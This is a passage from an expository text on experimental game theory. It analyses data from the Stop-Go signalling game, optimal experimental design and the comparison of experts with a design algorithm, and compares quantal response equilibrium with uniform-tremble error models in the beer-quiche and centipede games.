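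The third model is a form of learning called fictitious play. Players count what others have done in earlier rounds, treat the frequencies as a forecast, and choose the best reply. A Player 1 who has mostly seen Left goes in state b, and one who has mostly seen Right stops there. Player 2 counts how often Go has occurred in each state and puts these frequencies into Bayes' rule. (Balietti and colleagues misprint this last step in their appendix. They multiply both frequencies by the prior for state a, which is harmless only if players think the states are equally likely.)

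### Choosing an informative design

Before running the session, El-Gamal and Palfrey calculated which values of A and π would best separate the models. For two models, the measure is

I = Σ P₁(x) × log(P₁(x) / P₂(x)),

where x is a possible set of results, P₁(x) is its probability if the first model is true, and P₂(x) is its probability if the second is true. The logarithm is the amount by which the results x would shift the log of the odds towards the first model. The sum runs over everything that could happen in the session and gives more weight to results that are likely under the first model. I is therefore the shift an experimenter should expect if the first model is true. It is zero when the two models make identical predictions. With several rivals, an average of their probabilities takes the place of P₂(x).

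Statisticians call this the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Its value depends on which model one assumes is true, so a design that is good at confirming the equilibrium model might be worse at confirming a rival. Stephanie Wang and colleagues later proposed calculating the divergence assuming each model is true, then averaging the results weighted by each model's probability.

The next table compares the equilibrium model with the model without updating to show why A matters. Its values are for the case where the equilibrium model is true, the states are equally likely, players judge the prior correctly, and everyone knows that ε is 0.1. The last column is e^I for a single match, the factor by which a typical match multiplies the odds in favour of the equilibrium model.

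| A | Go in b, equilibrium | Go in b, no updating | Factor per match |
|---|---|---|---|
| just above 2 | 95% | 5% | 8.6 |
| 10/3 | 57% | 5% | 3.9 |
| 6 | 32% | 5% | 2.7 |

Choices in state a can't distinguish these two models, because both predict Go 95 per cent of the time. Player 2's choices distinguish them equally well at every A, because one model predicts that he chooses Left half the time and the other predicts 5 per cent of the time. A small A makes the models easier to tell apart only through Player 1's choices in state b.

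The full calculation, with all three models and unknown error rates, also favours even odds and an A as close to 2 as possible. The Caltech session therefore had the best prior, but its A of 3.33 was higher than ideal. The models still differ a good deal at that value.

### Fifteen matches

Player 1 chose Go in all 15 matches, five in state a and ten in state b. Player 2 chose Left in eight of the 15. The equilibrium model ended with a posterior probability of 0.99943, or odds of about 1,750 to 1 over the other two models combined.

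The equilibrium model fits the data poorly, although this result appears to support it. The probabilities below were calculated from these counts and the equilibrium formulas and are not results from the 1996 article. At the announced prior and with no errors, the model predicts that Player 1 will go in state b 60 per cent of the time. The chance that she does so ten times out of ten is 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6 per cent. Adding errors worsens the fit because it lowers the expected frequency. At ε = 0.2, the chance of ten out of ten is 0.2 per cent.

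These figures treat the choices as independent, although ten people made all 30. If some people like to go, a run of ten is less surprising. But that would also depart from the model, in which everyone mixes in the same proportions.

The next table compares the probability of the players' choices under several models and rules.

| Model or rule | Probability of the choices |
|---|---|
| Player 1 always goes, Player 2 flips a coin | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
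| Equilibrium with errors, averaged over its unknown parameters | 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Equilibrium at the announced prior, no errors | 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Everyone flips a coin at every move | 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| The two losing models, added together | 2.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The last figure follows from the posterior probability if the three models started out equally likely. It means that the two less probable models predicted the choices worse than coin flips would have. In the model without updating, at the announced prior, ten Go moves in state b and eight choices of Left must all be mistakes. That makes 18 mistakes in 30 moves, while even an error rate of 1 predicts only 15.

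The equilibrium model beat two models that did worse than chance by 1,750 to 1. It also beat chance by nearly 400 to 1. But the first rule in the table beat the equilibrium model by 87 to 1. If that rule had been a fourth candidate, with the same starting probability as the others, the equilibrium model's posterior probability would have been about 1 per cent.

That comparison is unfair to the equilibrium model, because anybody could write down the rule after seeing the data. A fairer comparison is with a whole family of simple rules, in which Player 1 in state a, Player 1 in state b and Player 2 each always take one action, always take the other, or flip a coin. Treating all 27 combinations as equally likely before the session gives these choices an average probability of 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, more than three times the equilibrium model's figure. Odds of three to one are weak evidence, and this family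 was also chosen after seeing the data, but the odds are still far from 0.99943.

### How misjudged priors helped the winner

The equilibrium model's average probability, 3.5 × 10⁻⁷, is almost twice the highest probability it could have reached with the prior fixed at its announced value. An average can't exceed the maximum, so part of the model's success must come from the assumption that players misjudge the prior.

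If both players believe that state a has a probability of 60 per cent, then in equilibrium Player 1 goes in state b 90 per cent of the time, which gives ten out of ten a probability of 35 per cent. If they believe it is 62.5 per cent, which is Player 2's cutoff belief, Player 1 always goes in both states and Player 2 chooses Left half the time, as in the rule in the first row of the table. The winning model therefore fits best when it makes the same predictions as that rule, which requires assuming that people who were told 50 per cent acted as if they had been told 62.5 per cent.

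Nothing in the session would have moved players towards that number. State b came up in ten of the 15 matches, so players who learned from experience would have thought state a less likely than announced. In equilibrium, Player 1 would then go less often in state b.

Risk aversion does little to explain the data either. Suppose that each player values a payoff of x dollars at x^r, where an r below 1 means that the player is risk-averse. Player 2 is then more willing to settle for the smaller prize, and the equilibrium frequency of Go in state b rises from 60 per cent to 0.6^r. But Player 1 also becomes more willing to take the certain $3. When r falls below 0.75, there are frequencies of Left at which she would rather stop in both states, and the equilibrium changes form. At r = 0.75, she goes in state b 68 per cent of the time, so the probability of seeing Go ten times out of ten is still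 only 2 per cent.

### Were the players making mistakes?

Player 1's choices were sensible, given how Player 2 behaved. Player 2 chose Left eight times in 15, so Go was worth 8/15 × $6 = $3.20 in state b and 7/15 × $10 = $4.67 in state a, against $3 for stopping. The margin in state b is thin. With only 15 choices, the true frequency of Left could easily have been below one half, in which case stopping would have been better there, but choosing Go was at worst a small mistake.

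Player 2's choice of Left is harder to justify. If Player 1 always goes, Player 2 learns nothing about the state from Go, and the states remain equally likely. Right is then worth $5 on average and Left $3, so the players who chose Left gave up $2 on average. They would have been indifferent only if they had expected Player 1 to stop in state b 40% of the time, but Player 1 never stopped in that state.

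About half of Player 2's choices were Left, as the equilibrium model predicts. But the model predicts Player 1's behaviour incorrectly, and it uses her behaviour in state b to explain Player 2's choices. Three rounds may not have been enough for players to learn how often Player 1 goes, since each Player 2 saw at most two earlier matches before making his last choice.

### The experts and the algorithm

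Balietti and colleagues returned to the game 25 years later to ask whether a computer could quickly find the most informative experiment, and whether it would do better than experts.

A match can go eight ways, because there are two states and two possible actions for each player, so 15 matches can produce 8¹⁵, or about 35 trillion, different data sets. For the original calculation, Balietti and colleagues considered 400 combinations of A and π and 56,644 combinations of the models' parameters, which brings the total to roughly 8 × 10²⁰ likelihood calculations. On a supercomputing cluster, they could finish only a simpler version with two players, which took about 72 hours.

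To save time, they used the models to simulate 10,000 data sets for each design instead of going through every possible one, though anything over 1,000 turned out to be enough. They also tested only some of the designs. After a few initial trials, their program estimated how informative each untried design was likely to be and how uncertain that estimate was. It then alternated between trying the most promising designs and the most uncertain ones, and stopped when new trials no longer changed the map. The search took about an hour on an ordinary laptop and found the same optimum, with π at 0.5 and A close to 2.

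For the comparison with experts, they emailed 811 researchers in December 2017, most of whom had presented at or attended conferences on behavioural and experimental economics. They described the game and asked the researchers which values of A and π would best separate the models. Of the 148 who started the survey, 55 finished it.

The answers for π and A ranged over most of the permitted values, and the median respondent reported being "somewhat not confident" about both. The most common choice of π was 0.5, which matches the algorithm. The most common choice of A was 6, the largest value allowed.

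The experts may have reasoned that bigger prizes make people concentrate. There is some evidence for that in experimental economics, but raising A, the ratio of the largest prize to the payoff from stopping, is a poor way to improve concentration because it also changes the game. An experimenter who wants participants to concentrate more can double all the payoffs, which leaves A and the equilibrium unchanged.

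The survey was also hard. The median respondent spent 11 minutes on a problem that a supercomputer had worked on for days. The description of the equilibrium model can't have helped, since it said players revise their beliefs about π after each round, although everyone knows π from the start. In the equilibrium model, Player 2 instead revises his belief about the state after seeing Go.

Even so, experts in other fields would probably struggle too. *Designing optimal behavioral experiments using machine learning* argues that scientific intuition is generally poorly suited to this kind of task, because models of behaviour can make subtle and surprising predictions. It also recommends searching for the design that is expected to give the most information.

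### Five designs online

In January 2018, Balietti and colleagues ran five designs of the game on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Each session had 14 participants. Three designs had even odds: the original with A = 3.33, the algorithm's choice with A = 2, and the experts' choice with A = 6. The other two were the design with the least expected information and one with an intermediate amount. When a participant dropped out, a computer program took over, and the researchers excluded anyone whose matches the program could have affected.

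As predicted, the odds between the three original models moved furthest apart at A = 3.33 and A = 2. According to the earlier table, a match with A just above 2 provides about twice as much information as one with A = 6, which helps explain why the algorithm's design needed less data than the experts' design.

The equilibrium model did best overall of the three, as it had at Caltech, but fictitious play did better at A = 6. Balietti and colleagues took this as a sign that people respond to A in a way the equilibrium model doesn't capture.

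In equilibrium, Player 1 goes less often in state b as A rises, purely to keep Player 2 indifferent. But people may look mainly at their own payoffs. If so, they would have no reason to go less often, and the equilibrium model's predictions would become less accurate as A increased.

If so, the experts' choice was useful. A calculation of expected information finds the design that best separates the models on the list, but it can't identify designs that would reveal behaviour none of those models predicts. An experimenter who had run only the algorithm's design would not have seen the equilibrium model fail at A = 6.

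The algorithm's design also has a flaw. When A is exactly 2 and π is 0.5, Stop-Go has many equilibria, but the formula that Balietti and colleagues used covers only the one in which Player 1 always goes. If Player 1 deliberately goes 70 per cent of the time in both states, for example, the formula implies an error rate of 0.6. The likelihood it gives the equilibrium model at A = 2 may therefore be too low. Setting A to 2.1 would have avoided the problem and lost little information.

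### Reinforcement learning

Balietti and colleagues then added a fourth model, a version of reinforcement learning that Alvin Roth and Ido Erev developed. Each action has a propensity, which is the sum of what the player has earned from it so far, with older earnings counting for less. The higher the propensity, the more likely the player is to choose the action again. The player needs no beliefs about the state or the opponent and doesn't have to know the payoff table.

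This model beat the other three in all five designs. Balietti and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning describes behaviour in the game best and that Bayes-Nash equilibrium doesn't describe it adequately. The article presents the fourth model as a response to the result at A = 6, but it had already appeared in the December survey of experts. Balietti and colleagues therefore can't have picked it to suit the data, which makes its success more impressive than that of the rule "always go, then flip a coin".

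The second conclusion, about equilibrium, also seems safe when judged against the Caltech data, where the model's one distinctive prediction about Player 1 failed. The first is more doubtful because it attributes a lot to experience, and players had little of it. The game lasted three rounds, so they made a third of their choices before seeing any results and never had more than two results to learn from.

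Another possibility is that people differ from each other and don't change. Suppose that seven first movers each face state b three times, and that some of them always go while the rest always stop. A model in which everyone goes half the time gives each person's three choices a probability of 1/8. A model in which people repeat whatever they did first gives them a probability of 1/2. Across all seven people, the choices are 4⁷, or about 16,000, times as likely under the second model. Nobody in the example has learned anything, but the result looks like evidence of learning. A reinforcement learning model has the same advantage, because a player's past earnings partly reflect which actions that player tends to choose.

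Wilcox (2006), in *Theories of Learning in Games and Heterogeneity Bias*, found that fitting one set of parameters to people who differ can severely bias comparisons between learning models. The bias tends to favour reinforcement learning over learning based on beliefs, such as fictitious play. Balietti and colleagues fitted one set of parameters to everybody. The bias should be at least as strong against the equilibrium model, which makes no use of a player's history.

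Learning models are hard to tell apart even without this bias. Healy and Park describe a 2000 study by Nick Feltovich in which whether reinforcement or belief learning did better depended on the game and on the measure of success. In *Learning and Equilibrium*, Fudenberg and Levine (2009) said they left most of this literature out of their survey partly because of such problems. They cited Wilcox's result and Salmon's finding that experimental data have little power to distinguish between learning models.

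There may also be no single best model. Huang and Golman (2024), in *The collective wisdom of behavioral game theory*, combined seven models of how people choose in simultaneous games played once. The best weighted average predicted new choices significantly better than any of the seven alone, because the models captured different patterns. Stop-Go is sequential, but its players could well vary just as much.

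There is very little data on the game, and more would help. The study by Balietti and colleagues appears to be the only one that ran the game again among the works that the economics index IDEAS listed in January 2026 as citing El-Gamal and Palfrey.

A longer session could distinguish learning from habit without a fitted model. Among first movers who went in state b, some won $6 and others got nothing, depending on Player 2's guess. If people learn from what they earn, the winners should be more likely than the others to go the next time they face state b, whereas winning should make no difference if they only follow habit. The Caltech session can't provide this comparison because no first mover ever stopped.

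## Do real mistakes look like coin flips?

In the Caltech session of Stop-Go, a Player 2 who chose Left gave up about $2 on average, while a Player 1 who stopped in state b would have given up only about 20 cents. A uniform tremble makes these two mistakes equally likely. The main objection to this assumption is that people take more care when a mistake would lose them more money.

### Errors that depend on what they cost

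McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, built a theory of equilibrium in which players choose better actions more often than worse ones, but not always, and each player knows that the others do the same. In a quantal response equilibrium, players respond imperfectly to the choice probabilities they expect from each other, and those expectations are correct.

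The theory needs a rule that turns payoffs into probabilities. The usual one is the logit formula. With two actions, the probability of choosing the first is

1 / (1 + e^(−λx)),

where x is the expected payoff of the first action minus that of the second, and λ (lambda) is the player's precision. At λ = 0 the player flips a coin. As λ grows, the player comes closer to always choosing the better action. One way to justify the formula is to suppose that players misjudge each payoff by a random amount, and choose whichever action looks better at the time.

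The odds of choosing the better action are e^(λx) to 1, where λ is the player's precision and x is the payoff lost by choosing the worse action. Tripling the loss therefore cubes the odds of avoiding the mistake. Suppose a player makes a mistake 5 per cent of the time when it lowers the player's payoff by 0.67. The odds of avoiding it are then 19 to 1, which requires a precision of about 4.4. At that precision, if the mistake lowered the payoff by 2, the odds would be nearly 7,000 to 1, and the player would make it only 0.015 per cent of the time. Under a uniform tremble with an error rate of 0.1, the player makes each mistake 5 per cent of the time.

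*Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1998) extended the theory to games with several moves. The error at each move is independent, as if a different agent made each of the player's moves. As Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018) point out in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, Bayes' rule then always gives a belief, as it does with uniform trembles.

In both models, splitting a choice into several moves can change how often each action is picked. A coin-flipping player who chooses among A, B and C all at once picks each a third of the time. If the player first chooses between A and "something else", and then between B and C, the frequencies are a half, a quarter and a quarter. McKelvey and Palfrey report that their theory's predictions about such differences match some experiments by Andrew Schotter and colleagues.

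### Stop-Go with logit errors

The Stop-Go figures here are calculated for A = 10/3 and π = 0.5, with payoffs measured in units of the Stop payoff. At a precision of 4, three equations must hold at once. Player 1's probability of Go in each state must be the logit reply to Player 2's frequency of Left, and Player 2's frequency of Left must be the logit reply to Player 2's belief after Go.

In the solution, Player 1 goes about 92 per cent of the time in state a and 54 per cent in state b, and Player 2 chooses Left 52 per cent of the time. When Player 2 chooses Left at that rate, Go has an advantage over Stop of 0.6 in state a and 0.04 in state b, and the logit formula converts these advantages into the 92 and 54 per cent. Player 2's belief after Go is then about 0.629, just above his cutoff of 0.625, so he chooses Left slightly more than half the time.

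| | Go in a | Go in b | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit errors, λ = 4 | 92% | 54% | 52% |
| Uniform tremble, ε = 0.17 | 92% | 55% | 50% |
| Caltech session | 100% | 100% | 53% |

The two models predict almost the same frequencies for different reasons. In the tremble equilibrium, Player 1 is indifferent in state b. With logit errors, an indifferent player chooses each action half the time, so Player 1 goes more than half the time in state b only because Player 2 chooses Left often enough to give going the higher expected payoff.

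Neither model predicts the pooling seen at Caltech at any precision. If Player 2 chooses Left at most half the time, Go is no better than Stop in state b, so Player 1 chooses Go there at most half the time. If he chooses Left more than half the time, Left must be the better reply, so his belief that the state is a must be above 0.625. That requires her to choose Go in state b less than 60 per cent as often as in state a. In both cases, she chooses Go in state b at most 60 per cent of the time. This limit holds for any rule under which players choose the better action more often, even if the two players have different precisions.

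An experimenter could find out which kind of error people make by doubling all the payoffs. The tremble equilibrium would stay the same, with Player 1 stopping by mistake in state a about 8 per cent of the time. With logit errors, that figure would fall to about 0.9 per cent. About 120 choices in state a at each level of stakes would probably be enough to detect the difference.

A lopsided prior would also help distinguish logit errors from the tremble. At π = 0.1, with the same precision and error rate as in the table, Player 2 chooses Left 21 per cent of the time under logit errors and 8 per cent under the tremble. In state a, Player 1 stops about once in 12 times under the tremble. Under logit errors she stops about once in 700 times, because Go is now very valuable to her there.

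### What an unexpected breakfast reveals

The models differ more in the beer-quiche game, where the bully has to judge from a rare order whether the stranger is weak or strong. Ordering quiche is a much worse mistake for a strong stranger, who prefers beer and may also have to fight a duel, than for a weak one, who prefers quiche. The logit formula makes a weak stranger's odds of ordering quiche e^(2λ) times those of a strong one, whatever the bully does. At a precision of λ = 3, which gives an error rate of about 5 per cent for mistakes that cost 1, this factor is about 400.

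| | Uniform tremble, ε = 0.1 | Logit errors, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak strangers order quiche | 45% | 10% |
| Strong strangers order quiche | 5% | 0.03% |
| Bully duels after quiche | 55% | 95% |

Under logit errors, strong strangers hardly ever order quiche by accident, so a stranger who orders it is almost certainly weak. As the precision rises, the bully becomes certain to duel a quiche-eater, which matches the prediction of the intuitive criterion. Under vanishing uniform trembles, he duels half the time.

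The logit model doesn't always agree with the intuitive criterion, however. McKelvey and Palfrey used it to select one equilibrium in each of the signalling games that Brandts and Holt had run, and in others from Banks, Camerer and Porter's *An Experimental Analysis of Nash Refinements in Signaling Games* (1994). Banks and colleagues had found that receivers tended to play as Nash equilibrium predicts, while senders seemed to follow no particular rule. McKelvey and Palfrey report that the logit selection predicted patterns in both sets of data, even where it contradicted the intuitive criterion. This is evidence that how much people lose by a mistake helps determine which equilibrium they reach. It is weaker evidence about the mistakes themselves, because the model selects an equilibrium by shrinking the error rate towards zero.

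### The centipede game again

McKelvey and Palfrey also used their 1992 centipede data to compare logit errors directly with coin flips. The logit equilibrium comes from working backwards from the last of the four moves, where Blue loses $1.60 by passing. At the estimated precision of 1.70 per dollar, Blue takes 94 per cent of the time. Red, at move three, therefore expects about $1.15 from passing, against $1.60 from taking, and takes 68 per cent of the time. At move two, Blue expects $1.26 from passing and only 80 cents from taking, so Blue usually passes. Red has even more reason to pass at move one.

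In the alternative model, players intend to always take, as the equilibrium without errors predicts, but sometimes choose at random. So many people passed that the model fits best when players choose at random every time.

That comparison puts the coin-flip model at an unnecessary disadvantage, because it assumes that players ignore each other's errors. If players take those errors into account, an error rate above 2/7 leads them all to pass on purpose until the last move. The third column of predictions below is calculated for that case, with an error rate of 0.63 fitted to the published counts.

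| Move | Players took | Logit errors | Coin flips, ignored by players | Coin flips, allowed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 25% | 50% | 31% |
| 2 | 38% | 32% | 50% | 31% |
| 3 | 65% | 68% | 50% | 31% |
| 4 | 75% | 94% | 50% | 69% |

Only the logit model predicts that taking becomes steadily more common. The next table gives each model's negative log-likelihood. Lower is better, and a difference of 1 means the data are about 2.7 times as likely under the better model. The second row is again a calculation, and the other figures come from the corrected tables that McKelvey and Palfrey published in 2015.

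| Model | Four-move game | Six-move game |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flips, ignored by players | 527.0 | 797.0 |
| Coin flips, allowed for | 472.4 | 613.2 |
| Logit errors | 424.9 | 534.0 |
| Logit errors, second parameter added | 402.5 | 454.4 |

Letting players allow for coin flips closes about half the gap to the logit model in the four-move game and 70 per cent of it in the six-move game. The remaining gap is enormous, although the odds overstate the evidence because many of the choices came from the same people.

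McKelvey and Palfrey concluded that logit errors could account for behaviour they had previously attributed to altruism. The last row suggests that altruism still plays a part. The two-parameter model predicts what would happen if 3 or 4 per cent of players always passed and the rest made logit errors, and it fits far better than a model with logit errors alone.

The estimated precision also differs between games. It is 1.70 per dollar in the four-move game and 0.61 in the six-move game, and the confidence intervals are far apart. At the four-move game's precision, a player at the last move of the six-move game would pass, giving up $6.40, about once in 50,000 times. In the experiment, four of the 26 players who reached that move passed. A few may have been altruists, but the main problem is that the formula predicts too few mistakes when the sums are large.

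Goeree and colleagues therefore also fitted a rule based on the ratio of the payoffs instead of the difference. The odds of choosing the better action are the ratio of the two expected payoffs raised to the power λ, so a mistake that halves the payoff is equally likely whether the sum is 20 cents or $20. With a single precision of 1.16 for both games, this rule predicts taking rates that rise from 16 to 69 per cent in the four-move game and from 5 to 69 per cent in the six-move game. The scores calculated from those predictions are about 426 and 495. The ratio rule roughly ties with the logit formula in the shorter game and easily beats it in the longer one, with one parameter instead of two. People apparently do make costly mistakes less often, but they seem to judge the cost relative to what is at stake.

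### When passing creates no extra money

In the constant-sum games described earlier, altruism gives players no reason to pass. Fairness doesn't either, because backward induction predicts the fair outcome. In *An experimental study of constant-sum centipede games*, Fey, McKelvey and Palfrey found that one version of quantal response equilibrium fitted the data best, ahead of several non-equilibrium models.

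A worked example shows why such a game is a good test. Suppose two players share $3.20, which is split evenly if the first player takes immediately. Each pass moves a quarter of the smaller share to the larger one and lets the other player choose whether to take the larger share. If the players pass on all six moves, the last player to move gets about 28 cents.

With coin-flip errors, both players intend to take at every move, however high the error rate, so the rate of taking is the same throughout. With logit errors, the rate rises from move to move because passing by mistake loses the player more money. If the next player takes, Red loses 40 cents by passing at the first move, and Blue loses $1.10 by passing at the second. At a logit precision of 1 per dollar, the players take 54, 69, 80, 86, 89 and 93 per cent of the time at moves one to six.

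Fey and colleagues observed a rise of this kind. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) quotes them as saying that the model "accounts for the pattern of increasing take probabilities within a match". Coin flips can't explain this pattern unless the error rate differs from move to move. Differences in players' willingness to pass don't easily explain it either, since the most willing players would make up a growing share of those still playing, and taking would become less common.

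### Can quantal response explain anything?

Haile and colleagues doubted that a good fit in one game is strong evidence for the theory. Quantal response equilibrium assumes that players misjudge payoffs by random errors that average zero. The logit formula also assumes that these errors are independent and have the same distribution. Haile and colleagues proved that if a theorist drops either independence or the shared distribution, some distribution of errors will reproduce any behaviour in any single game where players choose simultaneously, as long as every action has a positive probability.

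Their method is easy to apply to Player 2 at Caltech. If Player 1 always goes, Left is worth 1 to Player 2 and Right is worth 1.67. Suppose Player 2 judges Right correctly but overrates Left by 1 eight times in 15 and underrates it by 8/7 the other seven times. His misjudgements average zero, and he chooses Left exactly eight times in 15, as the participants did. Similarly chosen misjudgements make Player 1 go 99.9 per cent of the time in both states. The theory now fits the data that the logit version could not explain, but only because the misjudgements were chosen to fit them.

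In reply, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proposed conditions that any reasonable rule should meet. Every action must have a positive probability, and probabilities must change smoothly with payoffs. An action must become more likely when its own payoff rises, and better actions must be more likely than worse ones. In Stop-Go, the last condition limits the chance of Go in state b to 60 per cent. At that limit, the chance of ten Go moves out of ten is only 0.6 per cent, so data from a single game can contradict the theory after all.

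Predictions across games are a stricter test. Goeree and colleagues describe an experiment in which two sellers each choose a price between 60 and 160. The seller with the lower price sells one unit. The other has to match that price and sells only 0.2 units in one treatment and 0.8 in the other. Undercutting always pays, so the Nash equilibrium price is 60 in both treatments. The logit model's precision was estimated beforehand from a different game, so no one could have adjusted it to fit these prices. The model predicted average prices of 78 and 128, and the actual averages were about 69 and 121. It correctly predicted a large difference between the treatments, where standard theory predicts none.

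Precision doesn't always carry over so well. Haile and colleagues note that researchers usually estimate a new value for each treatment, and that a formal test in one earlier study rejected a constant distribution of errors. They propose checks that don't depend on the logit formula. One simple check applies to games with two actions. If the distribution of misjudgements stays the same and an action's payoff advantage rises from one game to another, people must choose that action at least as often.

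Friedman and Ward (2019), in *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games*, tested the conditions more directly by asking people what they expected their opponents to do. Participants played simple two-player games, in which one payoff took six values, and received no feedback. For both players, in every game, an action became more common as its expected payoff rose, at all levels of payoff. With a fixed error rate, the frequency should change only at the point where a different action becomes the better one. The gradual rise could also come from averaging people who switch at different points, or from inaccurate answers about beliefs, but it is still hard to explain by coin flips alone.

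The condition that better actions should be more common fit the data less well. Within some ranges of beliefs, participants in one of the two roles chose the worse action more than half the time. In those ranges, the better action was also more likely to pay nothing. Friedman and Ward explain this by supposing that each extra unit of payoff mattered less to people than the last. They also found that beliefs were noisy, so some apparent mistakes were sensible responses to inaccurate beliefs.

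Estimates of precision can depend heavily on how the analyst treats beliefs. Bland and Turocy (2024) compare two methods. The first solves for the equilibrium at each precision and picks the value that fits best. The second calculates each action's payoff from the choices people made, then fits the logit formula to those payoffs. For the 30 choices at Caltech, the first method favours a precision above 20, at which players make almost no mistakes that lower their payoffs. The second gives about 0.7, at which they do little better than flipping coins. Player 1's choices look very precise but Player 2's look random, and each method resolves this conflict differently.

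### Lapses and misjudgements together

The uniform tremble and the logit model each have one parameter, but the tremble's is easier to interpret. An error rate is a probability, so it means the same thing in any currency. The logit model's precision depends on the units of payoff, so a precision of 4 has no obvious meaning in a game with other stakes.

A better argument for the tremble is that some mistakes have nothing to do with judging payoffs. Someone who presses the wrong key, or has stopped paying attention, doesn't first work out how much they would lose by making a mistake. Higher stakes may make people more attentive, but tripling a loss seems unlikely to cut such lapses from one in 20 to one in 7,000. In the study of choices between gambles described earlier, the best-fitting model included trembles as well as tastes that varied from one choice to the next.

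The simplest way to allow for both kinds of error is to assume that players flip a coin with probability ε and otherwise follow the logit formula:

observed probability = (1 − ε) × logit probability + ε/2.

The chance of a mistake then falls as the payoff it loses the player rises, but never below ε/2. Most of the models in Healy and Park's simulations combine the two in the opposite way, which Healy and Park call spike-logit. The player chooses the best reply with probability 1 − ε and follows the logit formula only with probability ε. With two actions, the chance of a mistake is therefore at most ε/2. The calculations below use a precision of 4.4 wherever the logit formula applies.

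| Cost of the mistake | Coin flip, ε = 0.1 | Logit | Logit plus coin flip, ε = 0.04 | Spike-logit, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| almost 0 | 5% | 50% | 50% | 5% |
| 0.67 | 5% | 5% | 6.8% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 5% | 0.015% | 2.0% | 0.0015% |

Spike-logit suits people who nearly always notice which action is better, even when the difference is tiny. This seems less realistic than the logit formula when decisions are close, and it doesn't help explain large mistakes.

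The shape of the errors also matters less if the theory of what people intend is wrong. Healy and Park describe a 2020 study by García-Pola and colleagues, who designed 16 centipede games to distinguish between theories and tried both spike-logit and uniform errors. No single theory was enough, but a mixture of quantal response equilibrium and limited step-by-step reasoning fitted the data well.

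Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, reached a similar conclusion from ten earlier data sets. They fitted each model to some of the choices and scored it on the others. The model that predicted best assumed that people reason only a step or two ahead and make logit errors. It beat a model with similar reasoning but fixed error rates. However, only the players in the winning model allowed for each other's errors, so the comparison doesn't isolate the form of the error.

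People may also differ in precision. In *Heterogeneous Quantal Response Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchies*, Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer (2008) found evidence of such differences in their experiments. In some games, players seemed to underestimate each other's precision and so expected too many mistakes, unlike the players in *Vertigo*, who apparently expected too few.

To measure lapses and misjudgements separately, an experimenter has to vary how much Player 1 loses by making a mistake. In Stop-Go at even odds, stopping in state a lowers Player 1's expected payoff by 0.67 if Player 2 chooses Left half the time. Doubling or tripling all the payoffs would double or triple that loss. Under the combined model in the table, Player 1 would stop there by mistake 6.8 per cent of the time at the original stakes, 2.3 per cent at double stakes and 2.0 per cent at triple stakes. Two levels of stakes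 are enough to estimate ε and λ, and the third tests the model. With 150 choices in state a at triple stakes, the experimenter would have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one stop if there are lapses at this rate, but only about a 2 per cent chance if all errors follow the logit formula.
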